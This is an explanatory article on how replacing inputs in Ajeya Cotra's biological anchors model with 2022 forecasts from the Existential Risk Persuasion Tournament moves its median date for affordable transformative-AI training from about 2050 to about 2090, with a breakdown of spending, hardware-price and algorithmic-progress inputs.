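# The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's forecasts compared with the inputs to Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model

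## 2020 to 2022: Cotra's model and the forecasting tournament

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model estimates when the computation for training transformative AI will become affordable. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (July 2023), Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs and studies forecasting tournaments, replaced several of the model's inputs with 2022 predictions from superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record on short-range questions. This moved the model's median date from about 2050 to about 2090.

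Transformative AI (TAI) means AI with an effect on the world at least as large as the industrial revolution's. Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when it would arrive from the amount of computation needed to train it. Today's AI systems are neural networks, which learn by attempting a task an enormous number of times. After each attempt, the training program adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters. Researchers measure the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training run of 2019 produced AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, and took about 10²³ FLOP at a cost of around $1 million.

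In a 2022 guide to Cotra's model, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explained why the model focuses on computation rather than data or ideas. Many of the methods behind recent successes were decades old and became competitive only once researchers had more computation. The amount of computation used had also grown ten-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithms had become only 44 times more efficient since 2012. Cotra therefore pictured one very large trained system, general enough that many copies working across the economy would bring about the transformation. Her model compares the FLOP needed to train such a system with the FLOP that somebody could pay for.

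### The training requirements distribution

The first half of the model is a probability distribution over the FLOP needed to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used the human brain as a comparison. She made this comparison in six ways, which she calls paths in her spreadsheet.

Two of Cotra's anchors are based on computation that nature has already done. The lifetime anchor starts with a brain performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or roughly 32 years, which totals 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra doubted that engineers would come close to this figure, because existing models needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3, for example, had trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading. She therefore put the median a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP. For the evolution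 anchor, she assumed that 10²¹ ancestral creatures were alive at any moment, each performing about as much computation as a nematode worm, or 10,000 FLOP per second. Over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, that totals 10⁴¹ FLOP.

For the other four paths she used a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, the time in which it takes in as much information as a person does in one second. Cotra set it at about 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, and K·P^α is the number of data points that training needs. She took K and α from studies of how existing networks scale, with α near 0.8. In three of these paths, the model has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the number she would expect in an ordinary neural network with that value of F. In the genome path, it has only 7.5 × 10⁸, one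 for each byte of the human genome.

H, the effective horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It is about a second for predicting the next word of a text, but might be years for running a company. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought every value from one second to several years plausible, which is why the ordinary neural network appears three times, with median horizons of about 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year. Each thousandfold increase in H raises the median requirement by a little over three orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

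Several researchers told Cotra that the short end of the horizon range was plausible, because learning to predict what comes next might take nearly all the training compute, with harder skills needing little more. OpenAI's program for the game Dota supported this view, since it played strongly with a horizon of two minutes in matches that last about twenty. On the other hand, a transformative model may have to master complex new skills over months, an ability that natural selection shaped over generations. If even 1% of the training has to consist of such long episodes, they account for most of the compute. Cotra also tried a compromise in which a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%, and nobody in 2020 could measure the share.

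She then made one correction to all six paths. She reasoned that if the compute used to train AlphaStar, or a little more, were enough for TAI, some rich company would already have built it. So she ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and lowered the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime path's probability and moved its median to 10²⁸. It removed about 10% of the short-horizon path's probability and hardly changed the other four paths.

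| Path | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight | Most that better algorithms can save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2 orders of magnitude |
| Short horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% | 2 |
| Genome | Brain-scale computation, genome-sized parameter count | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 |
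| Medium horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 3 |
| Long horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback over months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% | 4 |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 5 |
| No path | More than evolution | none | 10% | none |

Cotra set the weights by judgement, starting with the hypotheses that require the most compute. She gave 10% to "no path", the possibility that even as much computation as evolution used would not be enough. She went no higher because machine learning had already matched some animal abilities with a tiny fraction of that computation; on her figures, the whole AlphaStar run used less than one second of evolutionary history. She put 80% on the compute for the long-horizon path, or less, being enough. Medium horizon got the largest single share because feedback over hours or days seemed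 to allow much more valuable work than feedback over minutes, and because she saw several ways to shorten tasks that at first appear to need months. But she granted that someone else could defend 25% for "no path", or about one third instead of her 80%. Hadshar and FRI warn that the model's output is very sensitive to this distribution.

### From requirement to date

The second half of the model concerns money. For any year,

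affordable FLOP = FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the largest single training run.

Both factors start from a value for 2025 and grow exponentially until they near a ceiling. FLOP per dollar rises as chips improve, at a pace set by the halving time of compute prices, up to a maximum of 10²⁴. Spending has its own doubling time and a ceiling of 1% of the largest national economy's GDP, which grows 3% a year. Cotra based the 1% on the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

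With Cotra's 2020 starting values, a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and the largest training run costs $1 billion, so that run can use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The medium-horizon median is about eight orders of magnitude higher. US GDP was roughly $21 trillion in 2020. At 3% annual growth, 1% of GDP would be a little over $2 trillion in 2100, which would buy about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP if FLOP per dollar were also at its ceiling.

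The requirement also falls over time, because better algorithms reach the same performance with less computation. The spreadsheet halves each path's requirement at regular intervals until it reaches the maximum saving in the last column of the table. Cotra allowed smaller savings on paths that need less computation to begin with, because she reasoned that they had less room for improvement. The short-horizon median can fall no lower than 10²⁹, and the evolution median no lower than 10³⁶, which is just within the 2100 maximum.

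The probability for a given year is then a weighted sum over the paths:

P(year) = Σ (weight of path) × (probability that the path's requirement in that year is no more than the affordable FLOP).

For instance, the medium-horizon path contributes half its weight, or 15 percentage points, in the year when affordable computation reaches that path's current median. "No path" contributes nothing, though the spreadsheet reduces its share from 10% in 2025 to 3% in 2100 to allow for a breakthrough.

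FRI and Hadshar worked in a copy of this spreadsheet and left most of it unchanged, including Cotra's weights, limits on algorithmic savings, both ceilings and the 3% growth rate. They changed the two starting values and the three rates at which prices, spending and requirements move. Hadshar gives her own opinion on whose numbers are better in a separate post, *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, which she published in a personal capacity and without FRI's review.

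The spreadsheet estimates the probability that someone could afford the training run by a given year, which is not the same as the probability that TAI will exist by then. In a 2021 AXRP podcast interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra called affordability her "proxy for when transformative AI would occur" and added that TAI need not look like one big model. Her colleague Holden Karnofsky explains what the proxy leaves out in his plain-language summary, *Forecasting transformative AI*. A developer must also hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the system a huge number of tries at the key task, and this last step could prove prohibitively hard. However, someone might find a much cheaper method than brute-force training. Cotra expected the extra requirements to matter more in the near term and cheaper methods to matter more in the long term, so she thought the model's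 probabilities were too high for early years and too low for late ones.

### Cotra's dates in 2020 and 2022

With Cotra's best-guess inputs, the model gave a probability of transformative AI of about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Epoch AI put the model's median at 2052. Cotra gave her own median as 2050, rounded to avoid implying too much precision.

In August 2022 she moved that median to 2040, with a 35% probability by 2036. Part of the shift came from hardware. She had based her 2020 price on renting Nvidia's V100 chip, but its successor, the A100, was two to three times as powerful. Large companies also paid two to three times less than the rental rate, and developers had learned to use about 50% of their chips' capacity, rather than the third she had assumed. Together these corrections raised her estimate of FLOP per dollar for 2025 nearly tenfold. At the pace of growth in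 her 2020 model, a tenfold gain brings the date forward by only about three years. This was partly offset by a slump in technology shares, after which she thought a billion-dollar training run by 2025 was a little less likely. Most of the shift came from lowering her estimate of the computation required. She was now considering AI that could automate AI research, which was a lower bar, and she found it more plausible that short-horizon training would be enough.

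### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June through October 2022, was already under way when Cotra published this update. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the aim was to bring together two groups with different expertise, superforecasters and specialists in catastrophic risks, to forecast dangers from AI, nuclear weapons and disease and answer dozens of related shorter-run questions.

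The tournament had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar and FRI swap the two figures in the comparison post, apparently by mistake. In a post on biological risks, FRI and Bridget Williams report that 89 superforecasters completed the survey before the tournament, more than the 80 participating superforecasters given in the comparison post. The superforecasters had earned the label in a 2015 study or in later tournaments run by the company Good Judgment, on questions with horizons of up to about two years. The XPT's questions were about 2030, 2050 and 2100, and nobody yet knows how well the superforecasters' skill carries over to these longer horizons.

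Participants first forecast alone and could write down their reasons. FRI then put them into teams, where they argued in writing and agreed on a team forecast. Each team also compiled a joint rationale with the best case for its median, the arguments for higher and lower numbers, and the points still in dispute. FRI paid bonuses for persuasive rationales and for correctly predicting what other participants would say, but few people changed their minds. In comments on FRI's announcement, some participants later complained of slow replies, hasty notes and teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. About 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out.

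Three of the questions bear on Cotra's inputs:

- **Question 46**, on spending: "How much will be spent on compute in the largest AI experiment", with answers for the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Unreleased models counted.
- **Question 47**, on hardware: "the lowest price, in 2021 US dollars, of 1 GFLOPS" on a widely used processor, for the same three dates. One GFLOPS is a speed of a billion operations per second, and the price was the chip's retail price at release.
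- **Question 48**, on algorithms: "By what factor will training efficiency on ImageNet classification have improved over AlexNet", for the end of 2024 and 2030. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and AlexNet is the network that set the standard for sorting them in 2012.

For each question, participants gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. For example, a 5th percentile of $10 million for the largest experiment would mean the participant thought there was a 5% chance that the true figure was lower.

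None of the three exactly matches a quantity in Cotra's spreadsheet. Converting the price of a chip's speed into FLOP per dollar requires an assumption about how long the chip will run, and progress in classifying photographs is a narrow proxy for progress towards TAI. FRI did not ask about the training requirements distribution. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question, about a third of those who had signed up, along with 14 to 21 experts, five or six of whom specialised in AI. FRI therefore based its main comparison on the superforecasters, who made the last changes to their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

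## July 2023: the two sets of inputs and the reasons for them

For the two starting values in Cotra's spreadsheet, Hadshar and FRI used the superforecasters' median forecasts for the end of 2024. For each of the three rates, they took the median forecasts for two dates and calculated how fast the quantity would have to grow to get from the first to the second:

doubling time = years between the dates ÷ log₂(later value ÷ earlier value)

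Swapping the two values in the same formula gives the halving time for a falling price. The formula uses the dates 2024 and 2050 for chip prices and spending, and 2024 and 2030 for algorithms. The spreadsheet then applies each rate from 2025 to 2100, subject to its ceilings.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecaster median | Most aggressive | Most conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ (in 2020); 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (in 2022) | 7.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ |
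| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 years | 7.5 years |
| Cost of the largest training run by 2025 | $1 billion | $35 million | $70 million | $10 million |
| Doubling time of spending on the largest run | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 6.7 years | 11.2 years |
| Halving time of compute requirements | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 years | 3.4 years |

The "most aggressive" column uses the group medians of the 5th percentile answers on chip prices and of the 95th percentile answers on spending and algorithms. The "most conservative" column reverses the percentiles.

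Cotra's halving time for prices is close to the superforecasters' most aggressive figure, but her inputs imply far higher spending than their medians do. By 2040, the largest training run would cost roughly $60 billion on Cotra's inputs and $120 million on the superforecasters' medians. Algorithmic progress is the only rate for which the superforecasters' median was faster than hers.

### The price of computation

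The FLOP per dollar implied by the answers to Question 47 depends on how long the chip runs and what fraction of its rated speed it achieves. At 5 cents per GFLOPS, for example, a dollar buys 20 GFLOPS. Over three years, that gives about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at a third of the rated speed, or about 9 × 10¹⁷ at half.

Cotra's 2022 estimate is 5.4 times the superforecasters' median. Hadshar and FRI attribute most of this gap to the wording of the question, which specified the retail price at release, whereas Cotra allowed for large companies paying two to three times less. A twofold discount would reduce the gap to 2.7 times and a threefold discount to 1.8 times, so the discount explains most of the gap only if it is close to threefold. The difference between 2024 and 2025 explains a little more, since at Cotra's rate of improvement a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation after a year. On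 the other hand, a retail price leaves out electricity and data-centre costs, which a rental rate normally covers. One team thought that these costs and researchers' salaries together exceeded the price of the hardware.

Some of the remaining gap probably comes from bad data. The question's description linked to a Wikipedia article that was out of date on recent graphics processors. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data. Many had relied on that article alone and predicted future prices worse than those already available. The team concluded that its forecast was faulty for every date and percentile. A second team complained of "erroneous inputs" and a shallow pool of forecasters. It is unclear how many people on other teams made the same mistake.

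The effect on the halving time depends on how forecasters reached their 2050 prices. If a forecaster starts from a price that is three times too high and applies a sensible rate of decline, the 2050 price will also be three times too high, but the halving time will be right. If the forecaster reaches a sensible 2050 price some other way, the decline from the inflated starting price will be too fast. In that case, correcting only the 2024 answers would make the superforecasters' halving time longer than 4.1 years, and so further from Cotra's.

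When Cotra set her own rate, she noted that prices had fallen more slowly from 2008 to 2018 than in earlier decades, which she thought probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the earlier, faster trend had lasted much longer and had survived more than one change in the type of hardware, so she was unwilling to extend a ten-year slowdown over a period several times as long. She also expected specialising chips for deep learning to bring a one-time sixfold gain within five to ten years. About a factor of three would come from cutting the cost of moving data, which made up 70% to 80% of the cost of a graphics processor, and about a factor of two from calculating with 8-bit rather than 16-bit numbers. Further ahead, she saw a substantial chance of new kinds of hardware, particularly optical computing.

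Of all her estimates, Cotra considered the hardware forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken", because she had neither read the industry's technical forecasts nor interviewed a hardware expert. She thought her forecasts were most solid up to about 2040.

Forecasters who expected higher prices argued that progress had slowed since 2010 and that chips were approaching physical limits. They also worried about a war over Taiwan, a weak world economy and competing uses for scarce minerals. One team suggested that chip designers might turn from speed to better memory, as Apple had done with its M1 processor. Others thought prices could fall faster, and one team cited Cotra's list of exotic technologies as a reason the decline might continue past 2040.

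The median forecast, a halving time of 4.1 years, is slower than the trends the teams quoted. It means an order of magnitude every 13 or 14 years. One team gave a historical trend of an order of magnitude every ten years, which is a halving time of three years. Cotra's halving time of 2.5 years means an order of magnitude about every eight years, a pace that the same team described as a possible return to the longer-run trend.

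Part of the disagreement may again come from the wording of the question. It asked about the retail price of a widely used processor's speed, so forecasters had no reason to include savings specific to machine learning, such as lower precision. Their medians imply that prices fall about 80-fold between 2024 and 2050. If Cotra's sixfold gain came on top of that, the fall would be nearly 500-fold and the halving time 2.9 years, much closer to her 2.5. This is an upper limit on the correction, because chips on sale by 2024 would already have had some of the gain. Hadshar and FRI think the longer-run difference comes mainly from disagreement about whether new technologies will arrive.

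### Spending on the largest training run

Cotra's figure of $1 billion for 2025 assumed that spending would double about every six months. She expected a training run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. A 2018 analysis by OpenAI found that computation in the largest runs was doubling in less than four months, although later work with more data put the doubling time nearer six. She also thought that excitement about deep learning would let several companies spend a few hundred million dollars on a run before it earned much revenue.

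Cotra based her spending estimates for the years after 2025 on what a company could afford. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash, and a large technology company's market value was typically about ten times its cash. She guessed that such a company could borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for a project as promising as transformative AI, which would raise another $100 billion to $500 billion. By 2040, a company might therefore spend hundreds of billions on the whole project. With salaries, data and smaller experiments included, the project would cost two to ten times as much as the final training run, which left about $100 billion for that run.

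Getting from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years takes a doubling time of a little over two years. Cotra expected growth to slow later as spending approached the ceiling of 1% of GDP. Her two precedents for that ceiling were the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP spread over five years, and the Apollo programme, which cost about 3.6% spread over its four peak years. The spreadsheet uses a doubling time of 2.5 years, and Cotra confirmed to Hadshar and FRI that it made sense to apply this from 2025 onwards.

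Many of the superforecasters instead multiplied current costs by a modest factor. One team wrote that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for the last few years, and placed AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, in the same range as PaLM, Google's large language model of 2022. Another team checked OpenAI's 2018 trend against later costs. On that trend, the largest experiment of 2021 should have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, whereas GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million. This was good evidence against the 2018 trend, but it did not show that costs would stay flat, since costs that doubled every six months or every year would also have fallen far short of that trend. Poleg estimates in *The price of the frontier* that costs rose roughly tenfold from GPT-4 to July 2026.

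Other arguments concerned events in 2022. Meta and Google were cutting budgets, and one team wondered whether recent spending had been mostly for show. Several forecasters cited DeepMind's work on Chinchilla, a language model that did well with fewer parameters than its rivals and more training text. They inferred that models with more than about 100 billion parameters would run short of data, and one team expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than Chinchilla. A forecaster on another team was unsure why the shortage would last, given how much video was available.

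Teams also argued that cheaper chips and better algorithms would reduce the cost of training. That is true for a model of a given size, but the cost of the largest run also depends on whether developers keep the savings or build something bigger. One team suspected that companies were reaching diminishing returns, so falling prices would mostly offset the desire for larger models. Cotra assumed the opposite, because a company that thought it could build transformative AI would have an enormous incentive to spend. Her $100 billion was a conditional estimate of what a company would pay if its spending had already reached $1 billion and it saw a prospect of building transformative AI. The superforecasters' forecasts were unconditional, so they had to include scenarios where nobody sees that prospect.

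A few forecasters doubted that "the largest AI experiment" would be a meaningful measure by 2050. They pictured systems assembled from separately trained modules, or long-lived models that developers improve a little at a time. Total spending could then grow a great deal while each experiment stayed small. A forecaster with this view could give a low answer to Question 46 and still expect plenty of computation to go into a powerful system. But in Cotra's spreadsheet, that answer counts as a forecast that the computation will not be affordable.

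Those who forecast higher spending cited competition between rich companies, the growing commercial value of AI and the possibility of a national or international megaproject. One forecaster gave extremely high figures because they assumed AI would cause explosive economic growth.

### Unreleased models and the experts' revision

Cotra expected the most expensive training run at any time to be for an unreleased model. She guessed that in 2020 such runs were already two to eight times the size of AlphaStar's. Question 46 also counted unreleased models, but Hadshar and FRI found that the forecasters did not highlight this possibility. They could not tell whether the forecasters disagreed with Cotra, had overlooked the possibility or had misunderstood the rules. Multiplying $35 million by two to eight gives $70 million to $280 million, the top of which is close to Cotra's conservative forecast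 of $300 million.

At least one participant did think of unreleased models. In August 2023, Ajeya Cotra wrote in *Language models surprised us* that both superforecasters and experts seemed to be "massively underestimating" future spending. Lukas Finnveden replied with an extract from the tournament's full report. The extract lists the possibility that the most expensive experiments will not be public among the arguments for *lower* forecasts. That makes sense only if the participant believed that secret experiments would not count, and Finnveden noted that the question had no such restriction.

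GPT-4 is an example, since OpenAI had not yet released it when the tournament closed. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023), a companion post that compares the same forecasts with a later model by Epoch AI, cites an Epoch estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train in August 2022. If that is right, the superforecasters' figure of $35 million for 2024 was already too low when they settled on it two months later.

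The experts' final median for 2024 was $60 million. Finnveden reported that they had started much higher than the superforecasters and come down after discussion, while the superforecasters had moved up slightly. He thought the experts' forecasts had already been too low and looked much worse after the revision. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, took this as evidence of groupthink among superforecasters, who in his experience deferred to one another a lot. The shift alone doesn't prove this, because experts who found the argument about flat costs convincing would also have lowered their numbers. With at most 21 experts answering, a few changes of mind could shift the median. Still, the discussion made the better-informed group's forecasts on this question less accurate.

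### One growth rate for 26 years

With a doubling time of 8.4 years, spending would grow from $35 million in 2024 to about $57 million in 2030 and about $300 million in 2050. The superforecasters predicted more for 2030. Cotra gives the two groups' forecasts for that year as around $100 million to $180 million. If the lower figure is the superforecasters', as their lower median for 2024 suggests, they expected spending to double about every four years until 2030 and then about every 12 or 13 years until 2050.

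The single rate therefore makes spending too low in the near term, by a factor of nearly two in 2030, and too high after 2050. If spending keeps doubling every 8.4 years, it reaches about $19 billion in 2100, compared with about $5 billion if it continues at the slower pace of 2030 to 2050. Both figures are extrapolations, because the superforecasters made no spending forecast for 2100.

Using the 2024 forecasts as values for 2025 matters much less, if one accepts the forecasters' own growth rates. Spending grows by about 9% in a year at the fitted rate, or 19% at the faster rate they expected up to 2030. If spending doubled every six months, as Cotra assumed, it would quadruple in that year.

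### Algorithmic progress

Both sides started from the same evidence. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI retrained a series of image classifiers until each matched AlexNet's performance. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had in 2012, and the six data points fitted a trend in which the computation needed halved about every 16 months. An older study by Katja Grace, covering six areas of computing, suggested halving times between 13 and 36 months.

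Cotra lengthened these halving times to between two and three and a half years, depending on the path. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a well-defined benchmark but not on a transformative model that does not yet exist. Halving the computation needed to train such a model might also require separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She said that she had spent less time on this than on any other major part of her model and that there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment.

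The tournament asked about ImageNet itself, so its participants had no reason to make such an adjustment. One team extended the historical trend and got a 382-fold improvement over AlexNet by 2024 and a 9,768-fold improvement by 2030, which is a 26-fold gain in six years. The superforecasters' median halving time of 1.6 years implies a 13- or 14-fold gain over the same period, so they expected progress to slow. Some doubted that anyone would keep working on the problem, since OpenAI's public leaderboard for training efficiency had received no submissions. Others expected researchers to favour accuracy and very large models over efficiency, or thought that learning to classify images well required some minimum amount of computation. Teams arguing for faster progress said that efficiency would matter more as computation became scarce, and that some recent networks already looked much more efficient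 than the record holder.

These are reasonable arguments about ImageNet, but some have little bearing on transformative AI. Researchers could abandon an old image benchmark and still find ways to train language models with less compute. Progress on ImageNet could therefore understate general progress as well as overstate it, and Cotra's adjustment addresses only overstatement.

Hadshar and FRI tested how much that adjustment would matter. They guessed that Cotra had started from 14 months at the fast end and raised it to 24, a factor of about 1.7. Multiplying the superforecasters' 1.6 years by the same factor gives 2.7 years, which is well inside Cotra's range and removes the apparent disagreement on algorithms. The change made little difference to the model's output. They left the adjustment out of the main comparison because Cotra had not explained her method and they did not want to add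 another subjective step.

### What the aggressive and conservative columns mean

The most aggressive and most conservative estimates show how uncertain a typical superforecaster was about the quantity being forecast. According to the comparison post, they "can be considered equivalent" to a 90% confidence interval for the median estimate, but that interval would show how far the median might have moved if FRI had recruited a different sample of superforecasters.

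Suppose all 31 superforecasters had given the same answers for 2024 spending: a 5th percentile of $10 million, a median of $35 million and a 95th percentile of $70 million. The confidence interval for the median would have no width, yet the columns would still run from $10 million to $70 million. One could estimate the real interval by ranking the 31 individual medians. If the participants were a random sample of superforecasters, the range from the 11th to the 21st would contain the wider population's median about 93% of the time. Hadshar is more careful in the companion post, noting in a footnote that the tournament's ranges are not directly comparable with Epoch's confidence intervals.

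Another problem with using the columns as ranges for the model is that each column assumes chip prices, spending and algorithms all turn out at the same extreme. A boom in AI might well push all three in the same direction, but unless they are perfectly correlated, all three reaching that extreme is less likely than any one of them doing so.

The growth rates have the opposite problem. FRI calculated the 6.7-year doubling time from the high answers for both 2024 and 2050, which imply spending of about $1 billion in 2050. It calculated the 11.2-year one from the low answers for both dates, which imply about $50 million. But spending could also start low and end high. If it grew from $10 million in 2024 to $1 billion in 2050, it would double every 3.9 years, much faster than the "most aggressive" rate but still slower than Cotra's.

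## July 2023: what the tournament's forecasts do to the model's dates

With the superforecasters' median forecasts in place of Cotra's inputs, the spreadsheet's probability that someone could afford to train transformative AI by 2050 falls from 46% to 20%. Hadshar and FRI ran the model with all three sets of superforecaster inputs:

| Probability that the computation is affordable | Cotra | Superforecaster median | Most aggressive | Most conservative |
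|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 8% | 3% | 6% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 46% | 20% | 32% | 7% |
| By 2100 | 78% | 60% | 71% | 31% |
| Implied median date | about 2050 | about 2090 | about 2065 | after 2100 |

The superforecasters' most aggressive inputs gave lower probabilities than Cotra's at all three dates. The experts' forecasts tended to be about an order of magnitude closer to hers, but mostly produced results similar to the superforecasters'. The exception was the experts' most aggressive set, which gave about 51% by 2050 and was the only set from the tournament to produce a higher probability than Cotra's.

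Cotra was willing to treat the model's output as a rough estimate of when TAI would arrive only for dates 10 to 50 years ahead, according to a passage from her report that Hadshar and FRI quote in a companion post on AI timelines. In 2020 that meant roughly 2030 to 2070, and a median of 2090 is well outside that range. She thought the model's probabilities were too low for distant dates, so by her reasoning a 2090 median is probably too late, even for someone who accepts every input.

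### How much computation the inputs buy

A rough calculation shows where the 40 years come from. It assumes plain exponential growth until a quantity reaches its ceiling, so it only approximates what the spreadsheet does. On the superforecasters' medians, the largest training run of 2025 can use

7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar × $35 million ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Under the tournament's forecasts, a dollar buys about 70 times as much computation in 2050 as in 2025 and spending is about eight times as high, so the largest training run can use 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Cotra's 2020 inputs start at 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, and FLOP per dollar grows about a thousandfold by 2050. Spending would also grow a thousandfold, to $1 trillion, but it reaches the ceiling of 1% of GDP in about 2047 and is roughly $510 billion in 2050. The largest run can then use about 2 × 10³² FLOP.

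The gap in 2050 is therefore a factor of about 16,000, or a little over four orders of magnitude. It breaks down as follows:

| Input | Cotra (2020) | Superforecaster median | Cotra's advantage in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 0.6 times |
| Growth in FLOP per dollar, 2025 to 2050 | 1,000-fold | 70-fold | 15 times |
| Spending in 2025 | $1 billion | $35 million | 29 times |
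| Growth in spending, 2025 to 2050 | 510-fold | 8-fold | 65 times |

Hadshar and FRI found that the growth rate of spending was the biggest single cause of the difference in the model's output, and that the rate at which prices fall caused most of the rest. A low starting level of spending matters less when it is the only input changed, although in the table it looks more important than the fall in prices. If spending started at $35 million and doubled every 2.5 years, as on Cotra's inputs, it would reach about $36 billion in 2050, one fourteenth of the $510 billion, and would catch up with the ceiling by about 2061. The effect of a slower fall in prices grows over time. On its own, it reduces the affordable computation 15-fold by 2050 and about 44-fold by 2060, when its effect is slightly larger than that of slower growth in spending.

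The most aggressive superforecaster inputs show the effect of spending most clearly. They start with cheaper computation than Cotra's 2020 inputs and have almost the same halving time for prices, so by 2050 a dollar buys nearly three times as much computation as it does under Cotra's. But the largest training run that year costs a little under $1 billion, so it can use only about 10³⁰ FLOP, less than a hundredth of Cotra's figure. On the most conservative superforecaster inputs, the largest run in 2050 would use less than half the computation that Cotra's inputs allow for 2025.

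According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, a study of the model's assumptions about hardware, all three components in the spreadsheet follow logistic curves, which begin exponentially and flatten as they approach a ceiling. FLOP per dollar levels off after growing by about six orders of magnitude, half as many as in the previous 60 years. The rough calculation uses plain exponentials, so it overstates the affordable computation. The overstatement is probably larger for Cotra's inputs, which come much closer to the ceilings by 2050.

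It still gives a fair picture of the delay. With the requirements falling at each side's rate of algorithmic progress, the affordable computation reaches each path's median requirement in approximately these years:

| Path | Weight | Cotra's 2020 inputs | Superforecaster medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 2029 | 2034 |
| Short horizon | 20% | 2038 | 2058 |
| Genome | 10% | 2045 | 2072 |
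| Medium horizon | 30% | 2045 | 2081 |
| Long horizon | 15% | 2063 | after 2100 |
| Evolution | 10% | 2078 | after 2100 |

The superforecasters' inputs delay the medium-horizon path, which has the largest weight, by 36 years, close to the shift in the overall median. The lifetime path moves by only five years, because the training compute it requires is low enough for even a cheap training run to reach fairly soon.

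By 2100, Cotra's inputs have reached both ceilings and allow about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP, while the superforecasters' inputs are still growing and allow about 4 × 10³³. The gap has shrunk from a factor of 16,000 to about 500, which is why the superforecasters' inputs give less than half of Cotra's probability for 2050 but about three quarters of it for 2100.

### Why faster algorithms help so little

The superforecasters expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did, which should bring the dates forward, but FRI kept Cotra's limits on how much computation better algorithms can ever save. At a halving time of 1.6 years, the lifetime and short-horizon paths reach their limit of two orders of magnitude after about 11 years, in about 2036. The genome and medium-horizon paths, which are allowed three orders of magnitude, reach theirs in about 2041.

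Cotra's slower rates lead to the same limits a few years later, in about 2045 for her short- and medium-horizon paths and about 2048 for her lifetime path. By 2050, the superforecasters' faster progress therefore makes no difference to the requirements of these three paths, which have 55% of the weight. It lowers the genome path's requirement about threefold and slightly lowers those of the long-horizon and evolution paths. But the long-horizon median is still about 800,000 times the compute available under the superforecasters' inputs, and the evolution median is more than 100 million times that amount.

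The limits also explain why the output barely changed when FRI checked a slower halving time of 2.72 years. At that rate, the short-horizon path reaches its limit in about 2043 and the medium-horizon path in about 2052. Under the superforecasters' price and spending forecasts, affordable computation doesn't reach those paths' medians until 2058 and 2081. Both paths reach their limits well before then, so reaching them seven to eleven years later makes little difference. Only the lifetime path moves, by about three years, and it has 5% of the weight.

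So the check does not show that algorithmic progress is unimportant to the date of TAI. Cotra chose the limits by judgement. Without them, a 1.6-year halving time would bring the medium-horizon date forward from 2081 to about 2056, while with a 2.72-year halving time the date would be about 2066, ten years later. The superforecasters' answers cannot settle whether the limits are right, because the question about algorithms stopped at 2030.

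### The dispute over the training requirements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had reviewed *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, argued in a comment on the post that the training requirements distribution is both the most subjective input and the one that matters most. Using Cotra's other inputs and a distribution he considered reasonable, he got a median of around 2030. A distribution more extreme than Cotra's could make the median arbitrarily late. Because the tournament had not investigated this input, he called the comparison "a nice exercise" for the real task of thinking about the requirements.

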